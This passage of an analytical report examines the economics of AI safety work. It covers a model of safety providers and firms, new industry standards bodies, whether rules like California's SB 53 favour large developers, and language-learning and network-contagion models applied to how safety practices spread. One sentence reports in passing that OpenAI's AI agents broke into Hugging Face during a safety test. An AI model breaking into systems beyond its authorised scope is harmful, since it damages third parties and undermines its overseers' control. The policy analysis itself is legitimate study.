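Tsoy measures investment by the number of examples used for safety training. If the provider collects *n* examples, they are worth *n*<sup>ρ</sup> to each firm, where ρ lies between 0 and 1 because general examples fit a firm's particular product less well than its own. The firm then adds *k* examples. Each further example prevents fewer accidents than the last, so at some total, *k*<sub>m</sub>, one more would cost the firm more than it saves. The firm adds just enough to reach that total:

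*k* = max(0, *k*<sub>m</sub> − *n*<sup>ρ</sup>)

With *k*<sub>m</sub> = 100 and ρ = ½, the provider's work is worth the square root of *n*. If the provider collects 2,500 examples, they are worth 50 to the firm, which adds 50 of its own. If the provider collects 6,400, they are worth 80 and the firm adds only 20. The product is equally safe in both cases. Further work by the provider makes the product safer only beyond 10,000 examples, when the firm has stopped adding any.

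The firms are free-riding on the provider here, but the arrangement can save a lot of duplicated work, because one investment by the provider serves every firm. The provider invests too little because it recovers only part of the saving through fees, and each firm keeps the rest. As long as the firms still add examples of their own and pay a flat subscription, Tsoy's formulas imply that the provider invests φ<sup>1/(1−ρ)</sup> times the amount that would maximise the whole industry's profit, where φ is the provider's bargaining power. With evenly balanced bargaining power (φ = ½) and ρ = ½, it invests a quarter of that amount. The firms would be better off if they jointly paid the provider to do more, but each of them bargains alone. Under these conditions, the shortfall wastes money but does not make products less safe, since the firms make up the difference with their own examples.

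A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals, so competition leads the firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. Competition can also reduce investment in safety, because each firm has less profit to protect when there are more competitors.

Relying on a careful supplier can be sensible for a small firm. In Tsoy's model, *k*<sub>m</sub> rises with the size of the market, which suggests that a firm with few sales would be among the first to stop doing its own safety work. This is an extrapolation, because all the firms in the model are identical. In the model, minimum safety rules for either the provider or the firms never lower investment, but strict rules cut profits. A firm may then stop using AI, or the provider may leave the market.

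Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risks, so its results do not carry over easily to the dangers that frontier frameworks address. A travel agency has a reason to prevent its chatbot's mistakes because it pays for them. But no company could pay for a pandemic that its AI had helped to start, so the incentive that drives investment in Tsoy's model is weakest for the most severe harms. The results also do not apply to a small developer that trains its own AI model, since it has no supplier to rely on.

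### Two new clubs

In 2026 two groups of companies began to organise safety standards and tools of their own. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put forward the first plan in July. He proposed a US-led body that would vet frontier models before release and could slow the industry if necessary (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokerage firms. In September OpenAI confirmed that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*).

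The three companies first wanted federal oversight for the body, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. They then decided to proceed without the government and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, as The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported. The body's working name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) lists its expected tasks as setting standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and certifying outside auditors. As of early December 2026, neither the companies nor any established outlet appears to have confirmed a launch.

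The comparison with FINRA makes the plan look stronger than it is. American law requires most brokerage firms to belong to FINRA, and a federal agency supervises it. An authority without government backing could not compel anyone to join, and the founders have not said what enforcement powers it would have. It would need to attract members, and certified auditors could help it do so, because a customer or insurer who trusts the certificate would not have to examine each developer's methods. That would help an unknown start-up more than it would help Google, provided the start-up could afford the audit.

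Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards and argues that each company should be responsible for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

The other group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, has more members and a looser purpose. NVIDIA announced it in July 2026, days after OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face during a safety test. Its members develop and share tools for AI safety and for defence against cyberattacks. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, runs the alliance. According to Tech.eu, the members include Microsoft, Mistral, Hugging Face, Adobe and Dell, but not Google, Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. By early August the alliance had more than 120 members and had proposed guidelines called SAFE, according to SiliconANGLE's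 *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026).

A smaller developer has a better chance of getting into the alliance than into the Frontier Model Forum, although the Linux Foundation vets applicants and hundreds were waiting. Free tools would directly lower its adoption costs. It is less certain that members will share useful information with their rivals. Asked about this, Mark Weatherford, NVIDIA's head of cybersecurity policy, pointed to the number of companies that had joined. But a long membership list can also mean that joining commits members to very little. Weatherford also said that NVIDIA wanted to get ahead of the debate in Washington about new AI laws, so the alliance is partly a political project.

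The alliance and the Frontier Model Forum compete to define good practice, but a company can join both, as Microsoft has. Smaller developers have also joined the leaders when the terms were open. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Cohere and Mistral signed an international call for AI safety in November 2026 alongside Anthropic and OpenAI, while Google and Meta did not.

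### Do the leaders write rules that only they can afford?

Critics suspect that the largest developers support common standards because the standards will hold back their competitors. A rule that costs every firm $3 million a year does a market leader little harm but may drive a start-up out of business. The leader can then raise its prices or win the start-up's customers, so it may benefit from the rule despite the cost.

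The newsletter AI Central argues that the signatories of the White House accord of September 2026 already have the safety teams, auditors and board committees that the accord describes. If Congress later turns the accord into law, the newsletter says, the signatories will have written rules they already meet, while open-weight developers and mid-sized competitors will have to start from scratch. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition law, has also described the leading companies' safety campaign as an attempt to lock out competitors through compliance costs.

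The argument depends on the signatories already complying, which is doubtful for some of them. Most published frameworks lack internal audit, and xAI, which signed the accord, appears to have no meaningful safety team. Size also doesn't predict which side a company takes. Meta opposes common standards even though it could easily afford to follow the rules. The dispute seems to be at least as much between large companies with different business models as between large companies and small ones.

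Supporters of common rules reply more directly that the rules can require less of small firms. California's SB 53, for example, covers only frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. It adds further duties for those with more than $500 million in revenue, including that of affiliates.

| Duty under SB 53 | Revenue up to $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
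|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new frontier model | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Yes | Yes |
| Protect staff who report catastrophic dangers | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | No | Yes |
| Tell the state about risks from using models internally | No | Yes |
| Give staff an anonymous way to report dangers | No | Yes |

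The charge that SB 53 entrenches large developers is weak. Most of the duties that apply to every frontier developer take little work. A company can write down a model's release date and intended uses in an afternoon, and it has to report an incident only if one occurs. Only companies that can afford it have to do the more expensive work of assessing catastrophic risks and maintaining a framework. A start-up that trains smaller models has none of these duties.

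The exemption also sacrifices some safety, because revenue is a poor guide to danger. A start-up with $50 million in revenue could train a model that helps people make biological weapons, and California would not require it to publish a framework. The EU bases its safety duties on how advanced a model is, so the same start-up could face all of them there. That approach protects safety better but puts a heavier burden on small firms. The two rules treat most companies alike, but they differ for small developers with very capable models, and such developers will become more common if the cost of training continues to fall.

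The charge is stronger against private standards, which no legislature has to approve. Some people in the industry fear that the planned Standards Authority will become a barrier to entry and that open-source developers in particular will have little part in writing its rules, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese financial news site's account of a report by The Information. The founders do not expect to include Meta or most open-source developers in the first round of evaluations, but could add them later, once a model passes a capability threshold that the authority would set. They have not yet decided who may become a member, so a smaller developer could come under the authority's standards without having had a vote on them.

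## When can partial adoption last?

In the simple coordination game described earlier, an industry in which only some firms adopt a practice moves toward adoption by all firms or by none. Economists have studied a similar mixture in language learning. In countries such as Belgium and Canada, only part of each language group speaks the other's language. In the economists' models, such a mixture can last if adoption costs some members of a group much more than others, and if the highest costs exceed what those members could gain. Applying these results to AI developers' safety practices is an analogy, and the numbers in the examples are invented.

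### Learning another group's practice

*The Distribution of Foreign Language Skills as a Game Equilibrium* (Selten and Pool, 1991) presents the general model. Each person has one native language and chooses which others to learn. The communicative benefit is proportional to the share of the world's population with whom the person has a language in common, and some people can count for more than others. The burden of learning is the difficulty of the languages multiplied by a factor for the person's own ability and inclination. Selten and Pool proved that this game always has at least one equilibrium.

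In this analogy, a developer's native language is the way it already tests its models and reports the results. The developer can also learn to use another group's tests, thresholds and formats, though this takes staff and money. It then gains partners who understand its work, such as other developers, auditors, customers and regulators.

A French speaker gains nothing directly when another French speaker learns English, because the two could already talk. The benefit of learning depends on what people in other language groups do. In the coordination game, by contrast, each new adopter made adoption more attractive to every firm that had not yet adopted. That effect is missing within a language group, so a few extra adopters need not lead all the others to adopt.

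### Why equal costs produce all or nothing

Church and King (1993), in *Bilingualism and Network Externalities*, studied a simpler case with two groups, in which learning costs everyone the same. Suppose 20 parties use one safety practice and 80 use another. The parties are developers and the organisations that deal with them, and each gains 1 for every party it can work with. A member of the smaller group that learns the larger group's practice can work with up to 80 more parties. If learning costs 70, all 20 members learn, and if it costs 90, none of them does. Members of the larger group don't learn the smaller group's practice at either cost, because each would gain at most 20.

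Both outcomes are corner equilibria, meaning that either everyone in a group learns or no one does. *Foreign Languages Acquisition* (Gabszewicz, Ginsburgh and colleagues, 2011) attributes this to equal learning costs within each group. If learning is worthwhile for one member, it is worthwhile for all of them.

When costs are equal, partial adoption can last in only one case, which is too fragile to matter much. *Learning foreign languages* (Ginsburgh, Ortuño-Ortín and Weber, 2007) describes an equilibrium in which some people learn and everyone is indifferent about doing so. With two blocs of 50 parties and a learning cost of 40, this happens when 20% of each bloc has learned the other's practice. Learning then gives access to the 40 parties on the other side who are still out of reach, so the gain equals the cost. If the share in one bloc rises to 21%, the other bloc's gain from learning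 drops to 39.5 and nobody there has a reason to learn. Members of the first bloc then gain 50 by learning, so they all do.

### What changes when costs differ

*Bilingualism and Communicative Benefits* (Gabszewicz, Ginsburgh and Weber, 2008) keeps the two groups but lets the cost of learning the other group's practice vary within each. Groups *i* and *j* have *N*<sub>i</sub> and *N*<sub>j</sub> members. For a member of group *i*, the cost is *c*<sub>i</sub>θ, where θ is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the group. The cost is therefore *c*<sub>i</sub> for the member who finds learning hardest, half that on average, and zero for the member who finds it easiest.

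Let α<sub>i</sub> be the share of bloc *i* that learns bloc *j*'s practice, and α<sub>j</sub> the share that learns in the other direction. A member of bloc *i* that learns can work with everyone, so it ends up with *N*<sub>i</sub> + *N*<sub>j</sub> − *c*<sub>i</sub>θ. If it does not learn, it can still work with its own bloc and with those in bloc *j* that have learned its practice, which gives it *N*<sub>i</sub> + α<sub>j</sub>*N*<sub>j</sub>. Learning therefore pays if

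*c*<sub>i</sub>θ ≤ *N*<sub>j</sub>(1 − α<sub>j</sub>)

The right-hand side is the number of parties in the other bloc that the member cannot yet reach. Because θ is spread evenly, the share of members below any cutoff equals the cutoff itself. Dividing by *c*<sub>i</sub> gives the share that learns, up to a maximum of 1:

α<sub>i</sub> = *b*<sub>i</sub>(1 − α<sub>j</sub>), where *b*<sub>i</sub> = *N*<sub>j</sub> / *c*<sub>i</sub>

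The ratio *b*<sub>i</sub> compares the most that a member could gain with the highest cost that any member faces. The same reasoning for the other bloc gives α<sub>j</sub> = *b*<sub>j</sub>(1 − α<sub>i</sub>), with *b*<sub>j</sub> = *N*<sub>i</sub> / *c*<sub>j</sub>. Putting the second equation into the first and solving for α<sub>i</sub> gives

α<sub>i</sub> = *b*<sub>i</sub>(1 − *b*<sub>j</sub>) / (1 − *b*<sub>i</sub>*b*<sub>j</sub>)

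This interior equilibrium exists if both ratios are below 1 or both are above 1, but it is stable only if both are below 1. If one ratio is above 1 and the other below, the only equilibrium is one where everyone in one bloc learns and no one in the other does.

In the earlier example with blocs of 20 and 80, if the highest cost in the large bloc is 100, then *b*<sub>j</sub> = 20/100 = 0.2. The result then depends on the highest cost in the small bloc.

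| Highest cost in the small bloc | *b*<sub>i</sub> | Small bloc that learns the large bloc's practice | Large bloc that learns the small bloc's practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.40 | 35% | 13% |
| 100 | 0.80 | 76% | 5% |
| 70 | 1.14 | 100% | 0% |

At a cost of 100, the formula gives 0.8 × 0.8 / (1 − 0.16), or about 0.76. A direct calculation gives the same result. When 5% of the large bloc has learned the small bloc's practice, a small-bloc member can gain about 76 new partners by learning the large bloc's. It learns if its own cost is below 76, as it is for 76% of the small bloc's members.

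Partial adoption by the small bloc ends once the highest learning cost among its members falls to 80, the size of the large bloc. Above that level, learning always costs some members more than they could gain from it. Smaller developers may well be in this position because many of their costs are fixed.

The model also implies that, if costs are equal, a larger share of the group with fewer speakers will learn the other language. Gabszewicz and colleagues cite surveys in which 40% of Dutch-speaking Belgians said they knew French, while only 12% of French-speaking Belgians knew Dutch. Dutch speakers are the majority in Belgium, so the figures fit the model only if one adds the populations of the neighbouring countries, which gives French 2.9 times as many speakers as Dutch. For AI developers, too, the prediction depends on which population is counted. A Chinese start-up may belong to the small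 bloc by a worldwide count, but if nearly all its customers and regulators are Chinese, it has little to gain from a format that American auditors prefer.

### What holds the mixture in place

The mixture is stable partly because each additional adopter in a bloc has a higher cost than the last, while its gain does not rise with the number of adopters in its own bloc. Learning in one bloc also reduces the other bloc's reason to learn, because fewer parties remain out of reach. If more members of both blocs than usual learn the other's practice, those with the highest costs no longer have a reason to keep it up. For the same reason, at least one bloc always has members who don't learn the other's practice. If everyone in the small bloc can already work with the large bloc's practice, a member of the large bloc would gain nothing by learning the small bloc's.

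The blocs' effect on each other can also make them diverge. When the small bloc learns more, the large bloc learns less, which gives the small bloc a further reason to learn. Whether the mixture lasts depends on how strong these responses are.

Suppose an outside event raises the small bloc's share from 76% to 90% in the example with a cost of 100. The large bloc's share drops from about 5% to 2%. Because so few of the large bloc can now use the small bloc's practice, the small bloc has a little more reason to learn, but only enough to support a share of 78%. The large bloc's share rises back to 4%, the small bloc's falls to just under 77%, and both continue returning to their original levels.

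If two blocs of 50 each have a highest cost of 40, both ratios are 1.25. The interior equilibrium, at which about 56% of each bloc learns, is unstable. If one bloc's share rises to 60%, the other's falls to 50%. The first then rises to 62.5% and the second falls to 47%, and the gap widens until all of the first bloc has learned and none of the second has. Because the blocs have the same size and costs, the initial disturbance alone determines which one learns.

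The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI and the Open Secure AI Alliance could become such a pair if they wrote incompatible rules for reporting test results. Although lower costs usually help adoption, the model implies that if the highest cost of learning the other group's format were 40, one group would eventually do all the adapting. If the highest cost were 200, 20% of each group would learn the other's format and the mixture would last.

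Firms can also buy help with adoption. *Foreign Languages Acquisition* adds to its model a language school that charges a fee and makes learning easier. A company that runs dangerous-capability tests for developers would have a similar role. Suppose there are two blocs of 50, the highest adoption cost is 200, and the company halves each client's cost before the fee. By the paper's formulas, the company's most profitable fee is 10. About 10% of each bloc then adopt without help, another 17% become clients, and the rest do not adopt. Adoption rises from 20% to 27% but remains partial, because clients must still pay the fee and half the original cost.

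### Many small groups and falling costs

The differences among smaller developers' model cards suggest that these firms are not a single group with its own practice. *Everybody's Talkin' at Me* (Brock, Chen and colleagues, 2023) offers a model closer to this situation, with one dominant language and several minority groups. Speakers of the dominant language learn none of the others. Minority groups that learn the dominant language can use it with one another as well as with the majority.

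This makes the small blocs' choices reinforce one another. Suppose the dominant bloc has 80 parties and the highest cost is 200. If there is one small bloc of 20, 40% of it learns the dominant practice. (The share was 35% in the earlier example because some of the large bloc learned too.) If there are five blocs of 20, each with its own practice, 67% of each bloc learns the dominant one. A small developer may therefore have a stronger reason to adopt the dominant practice when other small developers also have their own practices, provided that enough of them adopt the dominant one too.

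Size matters here as before. Brock and colleagues found that, if costs are high enough, a larger share of members learn the dominant language in smaller minority groups than in larger ones, because they have fewer partners within their own group.

Brock and colleagues also examine what happens if the cost of learning falls as more people learn. Safety work may behave like this, for instance when early adopters publish their test questions and train staff whom other firms later hire. In the earlier example of a single small bloc, 40% learn at a constant cost. If the cost would fall by 39% once the whole bloc had learned, the share settles at about 52%. If it would fall by 63%, each round of adoption makes further adoption worthwhile until the whole bloc has learned. Partial adoption therefore lasts unless costs fall rapidly as more people learn. This version of the model assumes that people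 decide afresh in every period and forget what they learned before, which Brock and colleagues call a simplification.

### How deeply one firm adopts

So far, each party has learned either the whole practice or none of it, so adoption has been partial only in the sense that some firms adopt and others don't. But much of the partial adoption among AI developers, such as Cohere's, consists of one firm adopting only part of a practice. A simple calculation, not taken from any of these papers, shows why a firm might stop partway.

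Let *d* be the depth of adoption, from 0 for nothing to 1 for the full practice. The firm has *N* potential partners, its benefit is *Nd*, and its cost is *cd*²/2. The cost grows faster than the depth because a sensible firm starts with the cheapest components. Going slightly deeper always adds benefit at the rate *N* and adds cost at the rate *cd*, so the firm stops where the two are equal:

*d* = *N*/*c*, up to a maximum of 1

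With 80 partners and *c* = 200, the firm adopts 40% of the practice. Its benefit is 32 and its cost is 16, for a net gain of 16. Full adoption would give it a benefit of 80 at a cost of 100, a net loss of 20. At *c* = 100 it adopts 80% of the practice, and at *c* = 80 or less it adopts everything. Partial adoption doesn't require firms to differ, so ten identical developers could all stay at 40%, as in the diluted industry described at the beginning.

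METR's counts are at least compatible with this, since the frameworks more often include periodic revision, which costs little, than conditions for halting a model's development, which could cost a great deal. The weak point is the assumption that adopting 40% of a practice brings 40% of the benefit. An auditor may learn almost nothing from a test report that doesn't state how hard the developer tried to draw out the model's abilities.

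In Brock and colleagues' main model, a person can learn the dominant language fully, partly or not at all. A partial learner gets a fraction *a* of the full benefit of communication when talking to someone fluent, but only *a*² when talking to another partial learner. If the same holds for firms and *a* is one half, two firms that each follow half of the common practice get a quarter of the full benefit. Partial adopters therefore depend on the presence of full adopters, and an industry made up only of partial adopters loses most of that benefit.

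Suppose that full adoption costs a member of the small bloc up to 200, partial adoption costs up to 60, and *a* is one half. Partial adoption gains a member 40 from its contact with the 80 parties of the dominant bloc, which is worthwhile for the two thirds with the lowest costs. Full adoption brings another 40 but costs up to 140 more, so only the 29% with the lowest costs choose it. As a result, 29% adopt fully, 38% adopt partly and 33% adopt nothing. All three groups persist because none of their members would gain by switching.

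The dominant bloc can lose by refusing to recognise partial adoption. In this example, a ban on partial adoption would raise full adoption from 29% to 40%, but the other 60% would adopt nothing. The benefit each party in the dominant bloc gets from the small bloc would fall from about 9.5 to 8. A certifier that recognised only full compliance could therefore reduce the amount of useful information in the industry.

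Brock and colleagues state that banning partial adoption harms the majority whenever some people would adopt partly, but this is too general. Suppose full adoption cost at most 70 and partial adoption at most 20, and four fifths of the small bloc adopted fully while the rest adopted partly. After a ban, the whole bloc would adopt fully, since even the member with the highest cost would gain 80 at a cost of 70, and the dominant bloc would be better off. Whether to allow partial adoption therefore depends on how many firms would adopt nothing if it were banned.

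Firms may also look at what similar firms do. Brock, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Partial Language Acquisition*, add a penalty for departing from the group's average choice. When the only options are full adoption and none, this pressure favours whatever most members already do. In the example where 40% of a small bloc would adopt without any pressure, the share falls to 30% if the penalty for being as far as possible from the average is 50, and to zero if it is 80.

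The effect is less predictable when partial adoption is possible. In the paper's numerical examples where partial learning takes few resources, mild pressure moves both full learners and non-learners toward partial learning. Stronger pressure then raises the number of full learners again, because the average is closer to full learning once the non-learners are gone. These simulations use particular values and don't establish a general result, but they suggest that a small developer that compares itself with other small developers, rather than with Anthropic or OpenAI, could settle for half the norm even if it had the resources to do more.

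### Less adoption than would be best for all

A stable mixture may still be a poor outcome, because a firm deciding whether to learn another bloc's practice ignores the benefit to the parties in that bloc, who would also gain a partner. Take the blocs of 20 and 80, with a highest cost of 200 in the small bloc. For the member in the middle of the small bloc, learning would cost 100 and bring about 70 new partners, worth 1 each, so it does not learn. If it did, those 70 partners would also gain 1 each, for a total gain of about 140, which is more than the cost of 100.

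Gabszewicz and colleagues calculate the shares that would maximise the two blocs' combined benefit after costs. The conditions are the same as before, except that the benefit of learning counts twice.

| Highest cost in the small bloc | Equilibrium: small bloc, large bloc | Jointly best: small bloc, large bloc |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 35%, 13% | 71%, 12% |
| 100 | 76%, 5% | 100%, 0% |

At a cost of 200, moving from the equilibrium to the best shares would raise the combined net gain by 23%. The small bloc, where learning gives access to more partners, learns too little, and the large bloc learns slightly too much because it makes up for some of that shortfall. The 2008 paper's conclusion that both sides learn too little in cases like this one is therefore wrong.

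Neither bloc would correct this by acting alone. Gabszewicz and colleagues show that if each group's government chose the best share for its own members, it would choose the equilibrium share again, because the neglected benefit goes entirely to the other group. Similarly, an association of small developers that considered only its members' interests would have no reason to push for more adoption. The two blocs would have to act together, or the large bloc would have to pay some of the small bloc's costs.

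Church and King reached a related conclusion for equal costs. They found that if a policy must treat all members of a language group alike, subsidies are justified only for learning the majority language. The equivalent for AI developers would be leading companies helping smaller ones adopt the dominant norm, for example by giving away test datasets. If this help cut the small bloc's highest cost from 200 to 100, each large-bloc party could work with about 15 of the small bloc's members instead of about 7. But each leading company would prefer that another one pay for the help.

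### Where the analogy with languages is weak

The calculations assume that every additional partner is worth as much as the last, but a small developer may care mostly about one regulator, a few large customers and an auditor. Suppose that in the example with a cost of 100, partners beyond the fiftieth are worth nothing. A small-bloc member already has 20 partners, so learning adds 30 valuable partners instead of 80. The large bloc's members already have more than 50, so they never learn. Adoption in the small bloc falls from 76% to 30%, although its members could still reach the same number of partners.

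Ginsburgh and colleagues allow for benefits that are not proportional to the number of partners. They construct a case where benefits grow as the logarithm of that number and fewer people learn a language when it has more native speakers. This result is probably not a serious problem for the argument, because it relies on the fragile equilibrium in which everyone is indifferent. If costs differ within each group and benefits are still logarithmic, more people again learn the larger group's language in the stable mixture.

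Their data are a better reason for caution. Ginsburgh and colleagues compared how many people in 13 European countries knew English, French, German and Spanish. The theory predicts that people whose own language has many native speakers will learn fewer foreign languages. This held for English and German but not for French or Spanish, and for French the relationship ran the other way. Each language's data covered only 11 or 12 countries, so neither the successes nor the failures are conclusive. Because the model fits only some of the languages, it can't give a precise forecast for AI developers.

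Being able to follow a practice is also different from following it. *The economics of minority language use* (Sperlich and Uriarte, 2019) compares how many people know a minority language with how much they use it.

| Language | Know it | Use it |
|---|---|---|
| Irish (2011) | 40.6% | 2.2%, daily and outside education |
| Basque (2016) | 28.4% | 12.6%, in the street |
| Welsh (2013–14) | 19.0% | 10.1%, daily |

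In Sperlich and Uriarte's model, bilingual people often don't know whether a stranger is also bilingual. Starting in the minority language can be awkward if the other person doesn't speak it, so some bilinguals begin in the majority language and end up using it even with one another. The mix of bilinguals who reveal that they speak the minority language and those who hide it is stable. Likewise, a developer that can produce a detailed risk report might not provide one because it can't tell whether a customer would understand or value it. Counting the firms capable of a practice would then overstate how many use it.

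The largest difference is that a safety practice is meant to protect the public as well as help firms understand one another, whereas a shared language benefits only the people who speak it. For example, a developer that finds and fixes a dangerous ability in its model also protects people outside the company. Firms in these models ignore that benefit when they decide what to adopt, so including it would leave the equilibrium shares unchanged but raise the level of adoption that is best for everyone. The models therefore understate how far adoption falls short of that level, even before counting anything that competition between developers adds to the shortfall.

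The substitution between the two blocs also works only for communication. If auditors and large developers learn to read a small firm's unusual test reports, the firm has less need to adopt the common format, and nothing is lost. But the firm still has to run adequate tests, because tests that would miss a model's ability to help make a biological weapon will miss it however many people can read the results.

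## Does following two practices at once help the common one spread?

A developer can keep its own safety practice and also follow the common one, at extra cost. This dual practice, which economists call the bilingual option, can help the common practice spread or stop it from spreading, depending on what the second practice costs and who deals with whom. In the two-group model, each firm considered everyone in the other group. Network models instead assume that a firm deals with only a few neighbours, such as its auditors, partners and large customers. Economists built these models for languages and technologies, so applying them to AI developers is an analogy.

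### How a practice passes from neighbour to neighbour

Suppose every firm uses an older practice, B, until a few take up the common practice, A. Two neighbours gain 1 − *q* each if both use A, *q* each if both use B, and nothing if their practices differ. A firm has to use the same practice with all its neighbours. If a share *p* of them use A, then A brings the firm *p*(1 − *q*) per neighbour and B brings (1 − *p*)*q*. A is at least as good as B when *p* ≥ *q*, so the firm switches once a share *q* of its neighbours use A. At *q* = 0.4, a firm with ten neighbours switches once four of them use A.

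Morris (2000), in *Contagion*, asked when a finite group of first adopters can convert an infinite network. His contagion threshold, ξ, is the largest *q* at which some such group can do it. Let Π<sup>*q*</sup>(*X*) be all the firms that have at least a share *q* of their neighbours in group *X*. Then

ξ = max{ *q* : ⋃<sub>*k*≥1</sub> [Π<sup>*q*</sup>]<sup>*k*</sup>(*X*) = all firms, for some finite *X* }

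where *k* counts the rounds of switching.

The threshold ξ depends only on the shape of the network. If firms stand in a line and each deals with the firm on either side, ξ is one half, because one converted neighbour is half of a firm's total. On a square grid, where each firm has four neighbours, ξ is one quarter. Morris also considers a line of groups of *m* firms, in which each firm deals with everyone in its own group and with one firm in each adjacent group. The threshold is then 1/(*m* + 1). For groups of three it is one quarter, since only one of a firm's four neighbours belongs to the group that has already switched.

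No network has a threshold above one half. If *q* is higher than that, a firm switches only when more of its neighbours use A than B, so every switch reduces the number of links between A users and B users. A finite group of adopters starts with a finite number of these links, so the spread must eventually stop. A practice worth less than the old one therefore can't take over this way.

A better practice can also fail to spread. At *q* = 0.4, A is worth 1.5 times as much as B, but in groups of three it never gets past the first adopters. A group of B users will keep B if each of them has more than a share 1 − *q* of its neighbours in the group. Morris shows that, if the number of firms within *k* steps of any one firm grows slowly enough, both practices can persist whenever *q* lies between ξ and 1 − ξ. Identical firms can remain divided here just because they have different neighbours, whereas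 a durable mixture in the two-group model required firms to have different costs.

### Firms in a line

A firm may also follow both practices at an extra cost *c*, which lets it deal with any neighbour. Two such firms use A with each other because A is worth more. Immorlica, Kleinberg and colleagues (2007) found in *The role of compatibility in the diffusion of technologies through social networks* that an old technology can sometimes survive only if this cost falls within a narrow, intermediate range. The line is the simplest network in which this happens.

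Suppose that *q* = 0.4 and a few adjacent firms have permanently adopted A. The border firm beside them has one neighbour that uses A and one that uses B. It gains 0.6 by using A, 0.4 by using B and 1 − *c* by using both. If it becomes dual, the next firm along has a dual neighbour on one side and a B user on the other, so it gains 0.8 by using B with both.

| Cost of following both | Border firm gains from A, B, both | Next firm gains from A, B, both | Result |
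|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6, 0.4, 0.9 | 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 | A spreads through dual firms |
| 0.3 | 0.6, 0.4, 0.7 | 0.6, 0.8, 0.7 | One firm becomes dual and B survives |
| 0.5 | 0.6, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.6, 0.4, 0.5 | A spreads directly |

If the cost *c* of following both practices is below 0.2, each firm in turn becomes dual. Once both of a dual firm's neighbours can use A, it gains 1.2 from following A alone but only 1.2 − *c* from following both, so it drops B. The common practice, A, therefore spreads along the line behind a band of dual firms.

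When dual practice costs between 0.2 and 0.4, the border firm still becomes dual, but it acts as a buffer because the firms beyond it can keep using B and have no reason to change. Above 0.4, dual practice is too expensive even for the border firm, so it switches to A outright. This puts the next firm in the same position, and A spreads along the whole line.

For other values of *q* below one half, A stops when

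1 − 2*q* < *c* < *q*

Below the upper limit, the border firm prefers following both practices to following A alone. Above the lower limit, the next firm prefers B alone to following both. The range between these limits exists only if *q* is above one third, which means that A is worth less than twice as much as B. The range runs from 0.3 to 0.35 at *q* = 0.35, and from 0.1 to 0.45 at *q* = 0.45. A common practice is therefore easiest to stop when it has only a slight advantage.

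Lowering the cost of following both practices can stop the spread of A or restart it, depending on the starting cost. Suppose the cost is 0.5 and A is spreading. If a regulator publishes a template that cuts the cost to 0.3, the firm at the border follows both practices and the spread stops. A further cut to 0.1 would restart it. So would a return to 0.5, because the firm at the border would then drop B. While the spread is stalled, each firm that deals only with B users gains 0.8. It would gain 1.2 if everyone used A, but it cannot do better by switching alone.

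Another option is to make the two practices partly readable to each other's users, for instance with a guide that matches one format's thresholds to the other's. If an A user and a B user then gain *x* from dealing with each other, the border firm has less need to follow both. At *q* = 0.4 the blocking range shrinks to between 0.2 and 0.4 − *x*, and it disappears once *x* reaches 0.2. But Immorlica and colleagues also found that limited compatibility between two technologies can help them hold off a third. Making two house formats easier to use together could likewise keep out a common one.

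### Groups that would not switch outright

On the line, A spreads at *q* = 0.4 without dual practice, so dual practice is never needed for A to succeed there. The groups of three are different. The outcomes below come from a calculation for this network, not from the papers, and assume the same *q* and one whole group already committed to A.

| Cost of following both | Line | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|
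| Below 0.2 | A spreads through dual firms | A spreads through dual firms |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | A stops at one dual firm | A stops at one dual group |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | A spreads directly | A spreads through dual firms |
| Above 0.6 | A spreads directly | A never enters another group |

Suppose using both practices costs a firm 0.5. The first firm to decide in the adjacent group has one neighbour that uses A and three that use B, so it gains 0.6 from A, 1.2 from B and 1.3 from both. It adopts both, and so does a second member. The third member now has three neighbours that can use A. It gains 1.8 from A alone and 1.7 from both, so it switches to A. The other two then drop B, and the next group faces the same choice. The adjacent group would never have switched to A if its members could not use both practices.

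At a cost of 0.3, the spread stops partway. All three members adopt both practices, but the cost is low enough for them to keep both, and the group beyond them has no reason to change. For the spread to continue, the cost of following both practices must be low enough for a firm to start doing so. It must also be either high enough that the firm soon drops B or low enough that the next group adopts both practices too.

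The range of costs that blocks A can vanish when neighbouring firms have more contacts in common. Suppose each firm in a line deals with two firms on either side instead of one. At *q* = 0.4, no cost then stops A, because the firm just beyond one that has just taken up both practices still has an A user among its neighbours. *Non-Exclusive Conventions and Social Coordination* (Goyal and Janssen, 1997) makes the general point that two practices coexist over a narrower range of costs when firms at the border share more of their neighbours. In the paper's main model, people spread evenly round a circle meet others within a fixed distance, so people next to each other share almost all their neighbours. If the better practice is also the less risky one, as A is here, it takes over whatever the cost of following both.

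Oyama and Takahashi (2010), in *Contagion and Uninvadability in Social Networks with Bilingual Option*, found that when A is both better and less risky, there is some network in which it spreads from a finite group, however burdensome it is to follow both practices. The range from 1 − 2*q* to *q* is therefore specific to the simple line. A policy-maker would need to know a good deal about who reads whose documents before using it to predict the effect of making a second document less burdensome.

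### When the better practice is riskier

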